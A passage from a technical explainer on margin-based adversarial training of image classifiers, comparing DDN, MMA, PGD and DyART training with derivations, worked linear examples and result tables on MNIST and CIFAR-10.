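For MNIST, Rony and colleagues set the cap at 2.4 and trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images. The learning rate, which scales each change to the weights, was 0.01 for the first 30 epochs and 0.001 for the last 20. For CIFAR-10, the cap was 1. To save time, they first trained the network on unaltered images for 200 epochs, then ran only 30 epochs of DDN training at the first stage's final learning rate, 0.0008. Their competition entry similarly started from a network already trained on ImageNet and continued with DDN examples from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of that dataset, with a cap of 1.

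The table shows the number of gradient computations per training image for each weight update. The PGD figures use the settings from Mądry and colleagues, and the MMA figures use those from Ding and colleagues. MMA also computes a weight gradient on the clean version of each correctly classified image.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 |
| PGD | 40 + 1 = 41 | 7 + 1 = 8 |
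| MMA | 40 + 2 = 42 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| DDN | 100 + 1 = 101 | 100 + 1 = 101 |

(MMA training also runs the network about ten more times per image for the bisection, without computing gradients.)

A DDN update therefore takes about two and a half times as many gradient computations as a PGD update on MNIST and nearly thirteen times as many on CIFAR-10. The difference over the full CIFAR-10 schedule is much smaller because 200 of the 230 epochs use ordinary training. That schedule takes $200+30\times101=3{,}230$ gradient computations per training image. PGD training for all 230 epochs would take 1,840, and DDN training for all 230 would take 23,230.

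Training on MNIST had no low-compute first stage, but the network is small. Attacking 60,000 images in each of 50 epochs would take about 75 minutes at DDN's measured speed on MNIST.

DDN needs many steps partly because it starts each search from scratch. The ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues used as a baseline had a median smallest alteration of about 0.12, and reaching that from the starting norm of 1 takes about 42 consecutive 5% reductions. After the first epoch, MMA training avoids much of this work by starting the search for each image at the margin it found for that image in the previous epoch. In *Self-adaptive Norm Update for Faster Gradient-based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Liu and Cao later set out to shorten DDN for use in adversarial training.

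### A worked example

A two-class linear classifier illustrates how changing the attack changes the training examples. Its weights have L2 length 5, and each point has a score $s$ that is positive when the classifier is right. A point's margin is then $s/5$, and moving it a distance $r$ straight towards the boundary lowers its score by $5r$. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$. The PGD budget and the DDN cap are both 1.

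Take three correctly classified points with margins of 0.3, 1 and 4, and one misclassified point with a score of −2.

| Point | Clean score | Fixed-budget score | Loss | Boundary-example score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.3 | 1.5 | −3.5 | 3.53 | about 0 | 0.69 |
| Margin 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.69 | about 0 | 0.69 |
| Margin 4 | 20 | 15 | 0.0000003 | 15 (capped) | 0.0000003 |
| Misclassified | −2 | −7 | 7.00 | about −2 | 2.13 |

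The fixed-budget attack moves every point by 1 and lowers every score by 5. The first point is only 0.3 from the boundary, so this attack pushes it well inside the wrong class, while the boundary search stops after 0.3. At a margin of exactly 1, the two attacks produce the same example. They also agree at a margin of 4, because the boundary search reaches the boundary but the cap then shortens the move to 1.

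The misclassified point needs no perturbation because it is already on the wrong side of the boundary. DDN's ordinary rule handles this case. Every point it tries is misclassified, so it shrinks the norm at all 100 steps and finishes at a norm of $0.95^{100}\approx0.006$, which changes the score by about 0.03. If the attack counts the starting point as a candidate, it returns the clean point. PGD training instead pushes an already misclassified image further into the wrong class.

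The losses somewhat exaggerate the difference, because the weight update depends on the slope of the loss. For the logistic loss, the slope with respect to the score $s$ has size $1/(1+e^s)$. For the first point, this is 0.97 at the fixed-budget example and 0.50 at the boundary example, so the fixed-budget example has about twice the slope but five times the loss. For the misclassified point, the slopes are close to 1.00 and 0.88. Fixed-budget training also gives the point with margin 0.3 almost twice the slope of the point with margin 1, while training on boundary examples gives both points the same slope.

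When the cap equals the budget, the methods differ mainly on points whose margin is below the budget, where the boundary example has the smaller perturbation. On CIFAR-10, most images are in this group. When DDN training began, a typical margin was probably close to the baseline network's 0.12, about an eighth of the cap of 1. After training, the median margin on test images was 0.82, still below the cap. On MNIST, the median after training was 2.55 and the cap was 2.4, so by the end of training the cap probably applied to roughly half of the images or more.

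In the linear example, the highest loss and the nearest error both lie straight toward the boundary, but in a neural network they may lie in different directions. The two steps can therefore train on different images with different losses, even when the margin is above the cap and both images are the same distance from the original.

### Examples short of the boundary

A capped example may lie short of the boundary. The third point in the table has moved 1 of the 4 units it would need to reach the boundary, and the classifier still gets it right by a wide margin. If an image's true margin is larger than the cap, the classifier must get the capped example right, because it makes no errors within that distance. "Training on boundary examples" therefore only loosely describes what happens to images with large margins.

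An inaccurate search can have the same result. Suppose the true margin of an image is 0.9, but the closest error DDN finds is at 1.2 in another direction. The cap shortens that alteration to 1, where the network may well classify the image correctly. The update then trains on a harmless image, even though an adversarial example existed within the cap and PGD with a budget of 1 might have found it.

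The cap is still useful. Without it, the boundary search would move the third point by 4 and bring its score to about 0. That point would then affect the weights as much as the point with margin 0.3, although it started much farther from the boundary. The cap also matters for real images, because a large enough change can alter what the picture shows. Rony and colleagues show a handwritten 0, altered to fool their own finished MNIST network, that looks like a 6. Training a network on that image with the label 0 would teach it the wrong answer.

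The cap also affects whether the training loss can show progress. An uncapped boundary example always sits at or just past the current network's boundary, where the correct logit is at best tied with another one. Its cross-entropy loss is therefore at least $\log 2\approx0.69$ however far the boundary has moved from the original image, and the only sign of progress is that the alterations get longer. With a cap, the loss on an image can fall towards zero once the margin exceeds the cap.

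MMA training has a threshold, $d_{\max}$, instead of a cap. When an image's estimated margin exceeds the threshold, MMA training leaves out the altered version, whereas DDN training shortens the alteration and uses it. Take a point in the linear example with a margin of 1.2, which gives it a score of 6. With a cap of 1, DDN training uses a version with a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31, which still affects the update. MMA training with a threshold of 1 would use only the clean point, whose loss is 0.002. For points with much larger margins, the choice hardly matters because the loss is tiny in both cases.

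### When the search fails

PGD always produces an image to train on. Even if it can't fool the network within the budget, its last image is still altered and has a higher loss. A minimum-norm attack can return no example, so the training step needs a rule for that case.

The DDN paper doesn't state what happens when the search finds no misclassified image. Its pseudocode covers only successful searches, returning the misclassified image with the smallest alteration. Rony and Hafemann write in their code notes that each training step finds an adversarial example close to the boundary, and they don't mention failures either. Ding and colleagues, who evaluated the released DDN models and compared the two training methods in an appendix, write that a failed DDN search returns the clean image and the network trains on that. Nothing in the pseudocode or the notes contradicts this, so it is the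 best available answer, though it comes from a rival group.

Failures were probably rare, since 100 steps of DDN always succeeded on the undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With 1,000 steps, it also succeeded on essentially every image against the finished DDN-trained networks, but Rony and colleagues don't give a success rate for the 100-step version used in training. When a search does fail, too small a norm is unlikely to be the cause. The norm can grow by 5% per step, so after 69 steps it would pass 28, the greatest possible L2 distance between two MNIST images. More likely, the gradients never led the search in a useful direction.

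Falling back to the clean image does no harm if the network really is robust around it. But if adversarial examples exist and the gradients fail to reveal them, the clean image has a low loss and the update does almost nothing to fix the weakness. Tramèr and colleagues described a similar danger in one-step training, where the loss can be low because the attack is weak. Misleading gradients would weaken PGD's examples too.

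MMA training treats a failed search as a very long alteration, which puts the image above the threshold, so no altered version enters the loss. Ding and colleagues present this as a difference from DDN training, and in their basic objective it is one. But the version they used for most of their experiments adds a clean loss for every image:

$$\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac13\sum_{\text{right}}L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac23\sum_{\substack{\text{right, margin}\\ \text{below }d_{\max}}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

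"Right" and "wrong" refer to the network's answer on the clean image. If the search fails, the image drops out of the third sum but stays in the second, so the network still trains on the clean version at a third of the full weight. So the two methods do much the same thing in practice.

MMA and DDN training also treat misclassified images in nearly the same way. MMA training separates these images out before running any attack and trains on them unaltered, at full weight, which saves computation. If an image is already misclassified, the shortest successful alteration has length zero, so there is no margin to enlarge until the network classifies the image correctly. DDN training runs 100 attack steps on each such image and ends with an almost unaltered copy.

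The difference matters most at the start of training. A network with random weights gets about nine in ten MNIST digits wrong, so the first DDN updates use mostly clean or nearly clean images. As the network learns to classify them, the search has to move them further, and the training examples become harder. PGD training at a fixed budget instead alters every image by up to the full budget from the first update, including images the network hasn't yet learned to classify.

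### The missing guarantee

Rony and colleagues concede that their method lacks the theoretical guarantees of PGD training. They argue that PGD training also relies on approximations in practice, so the two methods should be compared empirically.

The reply is fair about the search for examples. PGD may miss the worst alteration and DDN may miss the nearest one, and either error makes the network look safer than it is. An exact version of either search would support a similar check on a finished network. For DDN, a loss below $\log 2$ on the capped example means that the network classifies that example correctly. If DDN always found the nearest error, the margin would then have to exceed the cap, so no alteration within the cap could cause an error.

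The reply doesn't address the weight update. Danskin's theorem justifies the PGD training update under certain conditions. For DDN training, Rony and colleagues offer only the intuition that each update pushes the decision boundary away from the image. They don't prove that lowering the loss at the nearest boundary point increases the margin.

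## Does training at the boundary push the boundary away?

Training at the boundary pushes it away from a single image if the training step is small enough. Ding and colleagues supply the proof, which DDN training lacked. They show that using gradient descent on the weights to lower the loss at the smallest successful alteration increases the image's margin. In practice, each step uses a whole batch of images and only an estimate of each nearest boundary point, which weakens the guarantee considerably.

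Suppose an attacker can move an image in only one direction, and the loss is negative when the classifier is right and positive when it is wrong. If we plot the loss against the distance moved, the curve crosses zero at a distance equal to the margin. If an update pulls the curve down at that crossing, the classifier gets the old boundary point right, and the curve crosses zero further out. Pulling the curve down somewhere else may not help, because the curve's shape may change so that it crosses zero sooner.

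### The margin's gradient

The loss in this argument isn't cross-entropy but the logit margin loss, the best wrong logit minus the correct one:

$$g(\delta,\theta)=\max_{j\neq y}f_\theta^j(x+\delta)-f_\theta^y(x+\delta).$$

The smallest alteration with $g=0$ is denoted $\delta^*$, so the margin is $d=\|\delta^*\|$. The smooth version of the theorem assumes that $\delta^*$ is unique, that the norm and $g$ have continuous second derivatives near $\delta^*$, and that a certain matrix of those derivatives has full rank. Under these conditions, the nearest boundary point moves smoothly as the weights change.

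To find $\delta^*$, one minimises $\|\delta\|$ subject to $g=0$. The Lagrangian, which adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier $\lambda$, is $\|\delta\|+\lambda\, g(\delta,\theta)$. Its derivative in $\delta$ must be zero at the solution:

$$\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|+\lambda\,\nabla_\delta g=0 .$$

When the weights change slightly, $\delta^*$ moves so as to stay on the boundary, and $g$ stays at zero. Differentiating $g(\delta^*(\theta),\theta)=0$ with respect to the weights gives

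$$\nabla_\theta g+\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta g=0 .$$

The chain rule and these two equations then give the margin's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta d=\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|=-\lambda\Big(\frac{\partial\delta^*}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta g=\lambda\,\nabla_\theta g .$$

The awkward term, the rate at which the nearest point moves, has dropped out. What remains is the ordinary gradient of the loss at $\delta^*$, multiplied by a number. Taking the inner product of the Lagrangian condition with $\nabla_\delta g$ shows what that number is:

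$$\lambda=-\frac{\langle\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|,\;\nabla_\delta g\rangle}{\|\nabla_\delta g\|_2^2}.$$

In L2, $\nabla_\delta\|\delta^*\|$ is a vector of length 1 pointing from the image to the boundary. The vector $\nabla_\delta g$ points the same way, because $g$ climbs from a negative value to zero along that line. So $\lambda=-1/\|\nabla_\delta g\|_2$, and

$$\nabla_\theta d=-\frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(\delta^*,\theta)}{\|\nabla_\delta\, g(\delta^*,\theta)\|_2}.$$

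Going downhill on the loss at the boundary point is therefore going uphill on the margin.

Ding and colleagues print the formula with the same coefficient but without the minus sign. As printed, it implies that lowering the loss shrinks the margin, which contradicts their theorem and their remark below the formula. In their appendix, they correctly derive $\nabla_\theta d=\lambda\nabla_\theta g$ but drop the minus sign when solving for $\lambda$. The error doesn't affect the argument or the algorithm. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, later derived the gradient in a similar way, with the correct sign. Their version also covers other norms by measuring the denominator in the paired norm (L1 for L-infinity).

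A linear classifier confirms the sign. Take the score $w^\top x+b$ with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-5$, and a correctly classified point $x=(3,4)$. Its score is $9+16-5=20$ and the length of $w$ is 5, so the margin is 4. The nearest boundary point is $x-\tfrac{20}{25}w=(0.6,0.8)$, where the score is $1.8+3.2-5=0$. In this case one can differentiate the margin directly:

$$\nabla_w\frac{w^\top x+b}{\|w\|_2}=\frac{x}{\|w\|_2}-\frac{(w^\top x+b)\,w}{\|w\|_2^3}=(0.6,0.8)-(0.48,0.64)=(0.12,0.16).$$

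In the general formula, $g$ is minus the score, so at the boundary point its gradient in $w$ is $-(0.6,0.8)$ and its gradient in the input has length 5. The formula gives the correct value, $(0.6,0.8)/5=(0.12,0.16)$, whereas the printed coefficient would give $(-0.12,-0.16)$.

### Kinks, ties and step size

Most image classifiers don't satisfy the smoothness conditions. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their logits have kinks. The L-infinity norm has kinks too. Ding and colleagues give a weaker result for ReLU networks and sketch a proof. The proof uses a ball around the image with a radius equal to the current margin. The highest value of $g$ in the ball is zero, and unless the weights are already at a local minimum, some small change to them lowers it. Every point in the ball is then on the correct side, so the new margin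 is larger than the radius.

A version of Danskin's theorem applies to optimization over the ball because the ball stays fixed while the weights change. The theorem wouldn't apply directly to the margin, where the constraint depends on the weights. The result establishes only that a helpful direction exists, not that every gradient step follows it.

It also matters whether the nearest boundary point is unique. If an image lies midway between two parts of the boundary, lowering the loss at one nearest point leaves the image just as close to the other. A near tie causes trouble when the step is too large. Suppose the boundary is 1.00 away on the left and 1.01 away on the right. A step that moves the left side out to 1.10 may pull the right side in to 0.95, so the margin falls from 1.00 to 0.95 even though the loss at the old nearest point went down. The theorem therefore requires a proper step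 size, which nobody computes during training.

### Three cases for a fixed budget

The same reasoning shows how PGD training affects margins. Ding and colleagues suppose that an update lowers the highest value of the loss $g$ within the budget $\varepsilon$. The update can then only increase the distance from the image at which the loss first reaches its old maximum. How that distance relates to the margin depends on $\varepsilon$.

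- If the budget equals the margin, the old maximum is zero. The distance is then the margin itself, so the update enlarges the margin.
- If the budget is smaller than the margin, the old maximum is negative. The loss reaches it before the boundary, so the distance is a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises that bound.
- If the budget is larger than the margin, the old maximum is positive and lies beyond the boundary. The update raises only an upper bound on the margin, and the margin may shrink.

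The linear classifier above, with its margin of 4, illustrates all three. The table shows how one gradient step of size 0.25, taken at the worst point within each budget, changes $w$ and $b$.

| Budget | Highest loss within budget | Distance at which the loss reaches its old maximum | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 → −12.5 | 2 → 2.43 | 4 → 4.17 |
| 4 | 0 → −0.5 | 4 → 4.10 | 4 → 4.10 |
| 7 | 15 → 13.75 | 7 → 7.28 | 4 → 3.94 |

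With a budget of 7, the step does what PGD training asks of it. The worst loss falls, and the point at which the loss reaches 15 moves further away. Yet the boundary moves closer to the image. The step flattens the score, which helps far out on the wrong side but hurts at the boundary. (The budget of 2 gains more than the budget of 4 only because its loss gradient is more than twice as long, so the step is bigger.)

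The margin can shrink even when its lower bound rises. For example, the bound could rise from 2 to 2.4 while the margin drops from 4 to 3. The update guarantees only that no error lies within a distance of 2.4.

Under the theory, PGD training with a large budget should go better if the budget starts small, because most margins are close to zero at first. Ding and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity. With a fixed budget of 24 out of 255, training failed, and clean accuracy was 10.90%, about chance level. When they raised the budget steadily from 0 to 24 over the first 50 epochs, clean accuracy reached 58.36%. This result fits the theory, but it would also be expected if the early examples were simply too hard. At a budget of 20, PGD training worked without a schedule and reached 61.06% clean accuracy.

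### From the theorem to MMA training

If the right budget for each image is its own current margin, the obvious method is to train each image there. MMA training starts from the objective

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{\text{right}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x,y)\big)+\beta\sum_{\text{wrong}}L(\theta,x,y),$$

where "right" and "wrong" again refer to the clean image, $L$ is cross-entropy and $\beta$ sets the balance. The first sum is a hinge. Each correctly classified image adds a cost equal to the amount by which its margin falls short of $d_{\max}$, and nothing once the margin gets there. Without the threshold, training could keep enlarging margins that are already ample. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so the second sum just teaches the network their correct class.

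By the theorem, the way to lower the hinge cost is to lower the loss at each image's boundary point. Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the logit margin loss unstable in practice. The loss uses only two logits, and its gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class takes second place. They replaced it with a smooth version, the soft logit margin loss:

$$g_{\text{soft}}(\delta,\theta)=\log\Big(\sum_{j\neq y}e^{f_\theta^j(x+\delta)}\Big)-f_\theta^y(x+\delta).$$

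This is never smaller than the logit margin loss, and with ten classes it is at most $\log 9\approx2.20$ larger. It therefore reaches zero at or before the true boundary, so the distance to the point where it reaches zero is a lower bound on the margin.

The soft margin loss also has a gradient that points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient. The cross-entropy gradient is the soft margin gradient multiplied by the total probability that the network gives to the wrong classes, which is one half where the soft loss is zero. The algorithm can therefore use cross-entropy at the boundary examples and still follow the soft loss. For each batch, it does the following:

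1. Run the network on the clean images and separate the correctly classified ones from the rest.
2. For each correct image, run PGD followed by bisection, starting from the margin stored for that image in the last epoch, and store the new estimate.
3. Keep the altered image if its estimated margin is below $d_{\max}$. Otherwise drop it.
4. Update the weights on the combined loss given earlier, which also includes the clean versions of the correct images.

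Training includes a clean loss on correctly classified images to keep the attack working, although this loss isn't part of the margin objective. Ding and colleagues noticed that networks trained without it had a very flat loss around each image, which made it harder for PGD to find the boundary during training. Adding the clean loss made the loss curves from a clean image to its altered version steeper.

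To measure how many errors the white-box PGD attack missed, Ding and colleagues also added examples built on other networks, which should normally be weaker than a direct attack. At a budget of 8 out of 255, for a threshold of 32, these extra examples lowered robust accuracy by 7.39 points when training had used no clean loss, and by 3.02 points when it had. PGD therefore still missed some errors even with the clean loss. Oddly, adding the clean loss reduced clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%. They attribute this to a better search, which produced harder training examples and so shifted the balance towards robustness.

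The theorem's formula for the margin's gradient divides each image's loss gradient by the steepness of the loss at its boundary point. MMA training leaves out this division, as Xu and colleagues point out. Each image's contribution to the update is still in a direction that would enlarge its own margin, but an image where the loss is twice as steep contributes twice as much as it should. The total update is therefore not the gradient of the average margin.

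### What happened to the margins

To see whether margins grow as the theory predicts, Ding and colleagues estimated the L2 margins of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch, using 1,000 steps of DDN. They compared MMA training with a threshold of 3.0 against PGD training with a budget of 2.5. Nearly all the margins started close to zero, and both methods enlarged them on average. PGD training increased some margins beyond 2.5 but left many others near zero throughout, and Ding and colleagues conclude that it "gives up" on hard images. At the end, 37.8% of margins were below 0.05 after PGD training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training.

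The large-budget case allows this, but the comparison favours MMA training. A budget of 2.5 is the largest tried in this setting, and it greatly reduces clean accuracy. The PGD network misclassified 34.8% of all test images and the MMA network 17.9%. Misclassified images have a margin of zero. The histograms use training images, but these error rates are close enough to the shares of images with near-zero margins, 37.8% and 20.4%, to suggest that the networks misclassified most of those images.

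Their measurements on 1,000 test images, made with the Carlini-Wagner attack, include smaller PGD budgets:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Mean L2 distance | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 1.0 | 83.8% | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| PGD, budget 2.5 | 65.2% | 1.19 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |
| MMA, threshold 2.0 | 84.2% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| MMA, threshold 3.0 | 81.2% | 1.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |

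With a budget of 1.0, PGD training gives almost the same distribution of margins as MMA training with a threshold of 2.0. The PGD network with a budget of 2.5 has the highest mean margin, which is the quantity that MMA training is meant to maximise. Its mean is high because its large margins are larger, even though at least a quarter of the images have no margin. MMA training is less sensitive to its setting here. Raising its threshold from 2.0 to 3.0 lowered clean accuracy by 3 points, while raising the PGD budget from 1.0 to 2.5 lowered it by nearly 19.

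### One step, many images

The theorem covers one image at a time, but the model uses the same weights for every image in a batch. If a line has a blue dot at 0, a red dot at 1 and the boundary at 0.4, the blue margin is 0.4 and the red margin is 0.6. Moving the boundary away from one dot moves it towards the other, and the two margins always add up to 1. An objective that adds up margins, as MMA training does below its threshold, therefore has the same value with the boundary at 0.4 or 0.5. A support vector machine, the classical large-margin method, maximises the smallest margin and would put the boundary at 0.5.

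Real networks have far more freedom than a point on a line, so how often images conflict is an empirical question. Xu and colleagues answer it by measuring how fast the boundary moves relative to each image. Write $\phi=-g$ for the lead of the correct logit, $\hat x$ for the nearest boundary point and $\theta'$ for the direction in which training changes the weights. The margin then grows at the rate

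$$s=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x\,\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q},$$

which is the margin's gradient multiplied by the actual update. A negative value means that the boundary is approaching the image.

They applied this to PGD training on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. One network had received only ordinary training and had no robust accuracy, and the other was partly robust, with 42% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. They ran one training step on each network, using a single batch, and computed the speed for the correctly classified images in that batch. Among images with margins below the budget, 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second had a negative speed, meaning the boundary was moving towards them even though the update was computed from their own adversarial examples.

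There are two possible causes. These images all have margins below the budget, so the large-budget case applies and even an update for one image alone might bring the boundary closer. Or the updates for other images in the batch may outweigh theirs. Xu and colleagues show these "conflicting dynamics" only for single steps, so their result doesn't imply that 29% of vulnerable images end up with smaller margins. Over a full run, the boundary moves outwards overall. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training increases the distance to the boundary and makes the boundary less curved.

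### When the nearest point isn't the nearest

The search for the nearest boundary point can also fail. If it returns a point that isn't the nearest, lowering the loss there pushes that part of the boundary back, but the margin depends on another part and may even shrink. The formula of Xu and colleagues still holds if the point is locally nearest, meaning that no other boundary point close to it is nearer to the image, but it then gives the gradient of the distance to that part of the boundary, not of the margin.

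Even locally nearest points are hard to find in L-infinity. At such a point, pixels changed by less than the maximum should have no effect on the logit gap. Otherwise, the attack could use them to reach the boundary with a smaller maximum change. Xu and colleagues used FAB, a minimum-norm attack, and checked its results against relaxed versions of this and two other conditions. They measured speeds only on the images that passed, which were about 85% of correctly classified images with 100 iterations. With 20 iterations, almost none met the pixel condition.

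The nearest point can also change abruptly. As the boundary moves, another part of it may become the closest, or a new pocket of errors may appear near the image. Xu and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but their formula cannot predict either because it describes only the part of the boundary that the search has already found.

### DyART and the vulnerable images

Their own method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training or DyART, tries to reduce the conflicts by giving priority to small margins. Each correctly classified image with margin $R$ adds a cost

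$$h(R)=\tfrac1\alpha\exp(-\alpha R)\;\text{ if }R<r_0,\qquad h(R)=0\;\text{ otherwise.}$$

The slope of this cost is $-\exp(-\alpha R)$ for margins up to $r_0$, so increasing a small margin lowers the cost more than increasing a large one by the same amount. Margins above $r_0$ don't contribute. In the example with two dots, the exponential cost is lowest when the boundary is at 0.5. DyART includes the division by steepness that MMA training omits from the margin's gradient, and it adds the cross-entropy on clean images to the loss.

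To reduce computation, DyART also uses a soft boundary, with which FAB needs only one gradient per iteration instead of one for every class. The soft boundary replaces the best wrong logit with $\tfrac1\beta\log\sum_{j\neq y}\exp(\beta f_\theta^j)$, where a larger $\beta$ gives a closer approximation. At $\beta=1$ this is the soft margin loss of MMA training. DyART uses $\beta=5$, which reduces the largest possible error with ten classes from 2.20 to 0.44. Training runs 20 iterations per image and discards the roughly 5% of boundary points that fail two of the three checks. Because the method works only on correctly classified images, it begins with 10 epochs of ordinary training.

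Xu and colleagues repeated their one-step test on the ordinarily trained network with DyART. Among images with margins below 4 out of 255, 15.3% had a negative speed, compared with 29.2% under PGD training. Too large a budget can't explain these remaining cases, because DyART trains each image at its own estimated boundary. Conflict between images is the most likely cause, though the clean loss and the soft boundary may contribute.

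The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with L-infinity budgets in units of 1/255. TRADES is a variant of PGD training that splits the loss into one term for clean accuracy and one for robustness.

| Training | Clean | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 12 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.65% | 71.24% | 53.20% | 32.94% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 70.68% | 54.28% | 36.65% | 21.59% |
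| DyART | 85.55% | 71.73% | 54.69% | 35.74% | 20.79% |

DyART improves robust accuracy over PGD training by 1.5 points at a budget of 8 and by nearly 5 at a budget of 16, with the same clean accuracy. TRADES is slightly better at the two larger budgets but loses almost 3 points on clean images. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART has the highest clean and robust accuracy at every budget, though it leads the next-best method by only 0.23 points at a budget of 8. These improvements are real but small, given that DyART halves the share of vulnerable images that the boundary moves toward.

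Prioritising small margins probably accounts for little of the gain. In the main CIFAR-10 runs, $\alpha$ was 3 and $r_0$ was 16 out of 255, or 0.063, so an image at the threshold got nearly as much weight as one on the boundary ($\exp(-3\times0.063)=83\%$). In separate runs with a different normalisation layer, Xu and colleagues varied only $\alpha$. With $\alpha=0$, the slope is the same for every margin below the threshold, and robust accuracy at a budget of 8 was 49.65%, compared with 50.03% for $\alpha=8$. Clean accuracy rose more, from 83.85% to 85.64%. Even with $\alpha=0$, the network was eleven points more robust than one trained with MMA in the same set-up, so most of DyART's advantage over MMA must come from its other changes, such as the scaling of the gradient, the closer soft boundary, the different search or the heavier weight on margins.

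### Which parts of a margin method matter?

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, tried to separate these parts by starting from a simpler margin loss from Elsayed and colleagues (2018) and adding pieces of DyART to it. The simpler loss estimates the margin from the clean image with one linear step, as DeepFool does at each iteration, and never searches for the boundary. It divides the gap between two logits by the size of the gap's gradient. Differentiating that denominator with respect to the weights would take a lot of computation, so the method treats it as a constant.

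They trained VGG-16, a fairly small and older network, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255. One test used only APGD-CE, the version of Auto-PGD that maximises cross-entropy. The other used all of AutoAttack, which combines APGD-CE with a targeted Auto-PGD attack, FAB and the black-box Square attack. In the table, $\lambda$ is the weight on the margin term, and each row shows the model with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE.

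| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| with ordinary training first | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| with ordinary training first and exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| with ordinary training first and exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| with FAB for the margin | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| with FAB and the soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
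| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Brooks and colleagues conclude that it helps to start with ordinary training and to penalise small margins more heavily. They also find that computing the margin's gradient accurately helps greatly, though estimating the margin itself more accurately doesn't necessarily help.

The AutoAttack column supports only the last of these conclusions. The network that scored 49.26% against APGD-CE had almost no robustness against the full set of attacks, so nearly all its images had adversarial examples within the budget, and APGD-CE had missed many of them. A higher APGD-CE score may just mean that a network had become harder to attack through cross-entropy, not that its margins had grown.

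Another problem with the case for the exponential cost is that the weight on the margin term also changed. At the usual weight of 25, adding the exponential cost made no improvement. The large improvement came when the weight was raised to 1,000, and there is no run of the simple loss at that weight for comparison. If $\alpha$ was 3, as in the DyART runs, the exponential and simple losses have nearly the same slope for small margins, so the fortyfold increase in weight is the likelier explanation.

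DyART's 33% robust accuracy fell only slightly under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 16 points below the ordinary network's 89.24%. Brooks and colleagues suspect that the more accurate margin gradient explains DyART's robustness. They didn't train a network with every part of DyART except that gradient, so their experiment doesn't show whether they are right.

The linear example gives a reason to think they are right. The simple loss estimates the margin exactly, as $20/5=4$. But with the 5 held constant, its gradient in $w$ is $(3,4)/5=(0.6,0.8)$, five times the true value of $(0.12,0.16)$, while its gradient in $b$ is the correct 0.2. Doubling both $w$ and $b$ doubles every score but doesn't move the boundary. In this direction, the true gradient gives $0.12\times3+0.16\times4-0.2\times5=0$, but the gradient with the 5 held constant gives $0.6\times3+0.8\times4-0.2\times5=4$.

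Training with that gradient can therefore keep making the logits larger, even though scaling them up neither moves the boundary nor lowers the margin loss. Very large logits also make the cross-entropy gradient vanish around correctly classified images, so APGD-CE would fail even where other attacks could still find adversarial examples. Brooks and colleagues didn't measure the size of the logits, but their table shows the pattern one would expect if this had happened.

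## What did the first experiments find?

In 2018, Rony and colleagues compared ordinary training, DDN training and PGD training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained the ordinary and DDN networks themselves and downloaded the PGD networks from Mądry's group. The DDN networks resisted L2 attacks best, by a wide margin, and the 2019 conference version of the paper has the same headline figures. But Mądry's group had trained its networks to resist L-infinity attacks, so the experiments can't show whether boundary examples are better for training than fixed-budget ones.

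### Three attacks on each network

For MNIST, Rony's group used Carlini and Wagner's small network, with four convolutional layers (which slide small filters across the image) and three fully connected ones. For CIFAR-10 they used a much larger network, a 28-layer Wide ResNet ten times as wide as the standard version. On each dataset, the ordinarily trained baseline had the same design as the DDN network.

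The researchers ran three white-box attacks on every network: the full Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool with up to 100 steps, and DDN with 1,000 steps. Since no attack can underestimate a margin, they kept the smallest successful alteration of the three for each image. For example, if DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and DDN fool the network with alterations of length 4.0, 1.8 and 1.4, the image counts as an error at a budget of 1.5, even though only DDN succeeded within that budget.

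| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at smaller L2 budget | Accuracy at larger L2 budget | Median smallest alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (budgets 1.5 and 2.0) | Ordinary | 99.44% | 40.8% | 9.2% | 1.39 |
| | PGD, downloaded | 98.53% | 67.3% | 38.6% | 1.83 |
| | DDN | 99.01% | 87.2% | 74.8% | 2.55 |
| CIFAR-10 (budgets 0.5 and 1.0) | Ordinary | – | 0.1% | 0% | 0.12 |
| | PGD, downloaded | 87.3% | 56.1% | 24.4% | 0.58 |
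| | DDN | 89.0% | 67.6% | 39.9% | 0.82 |
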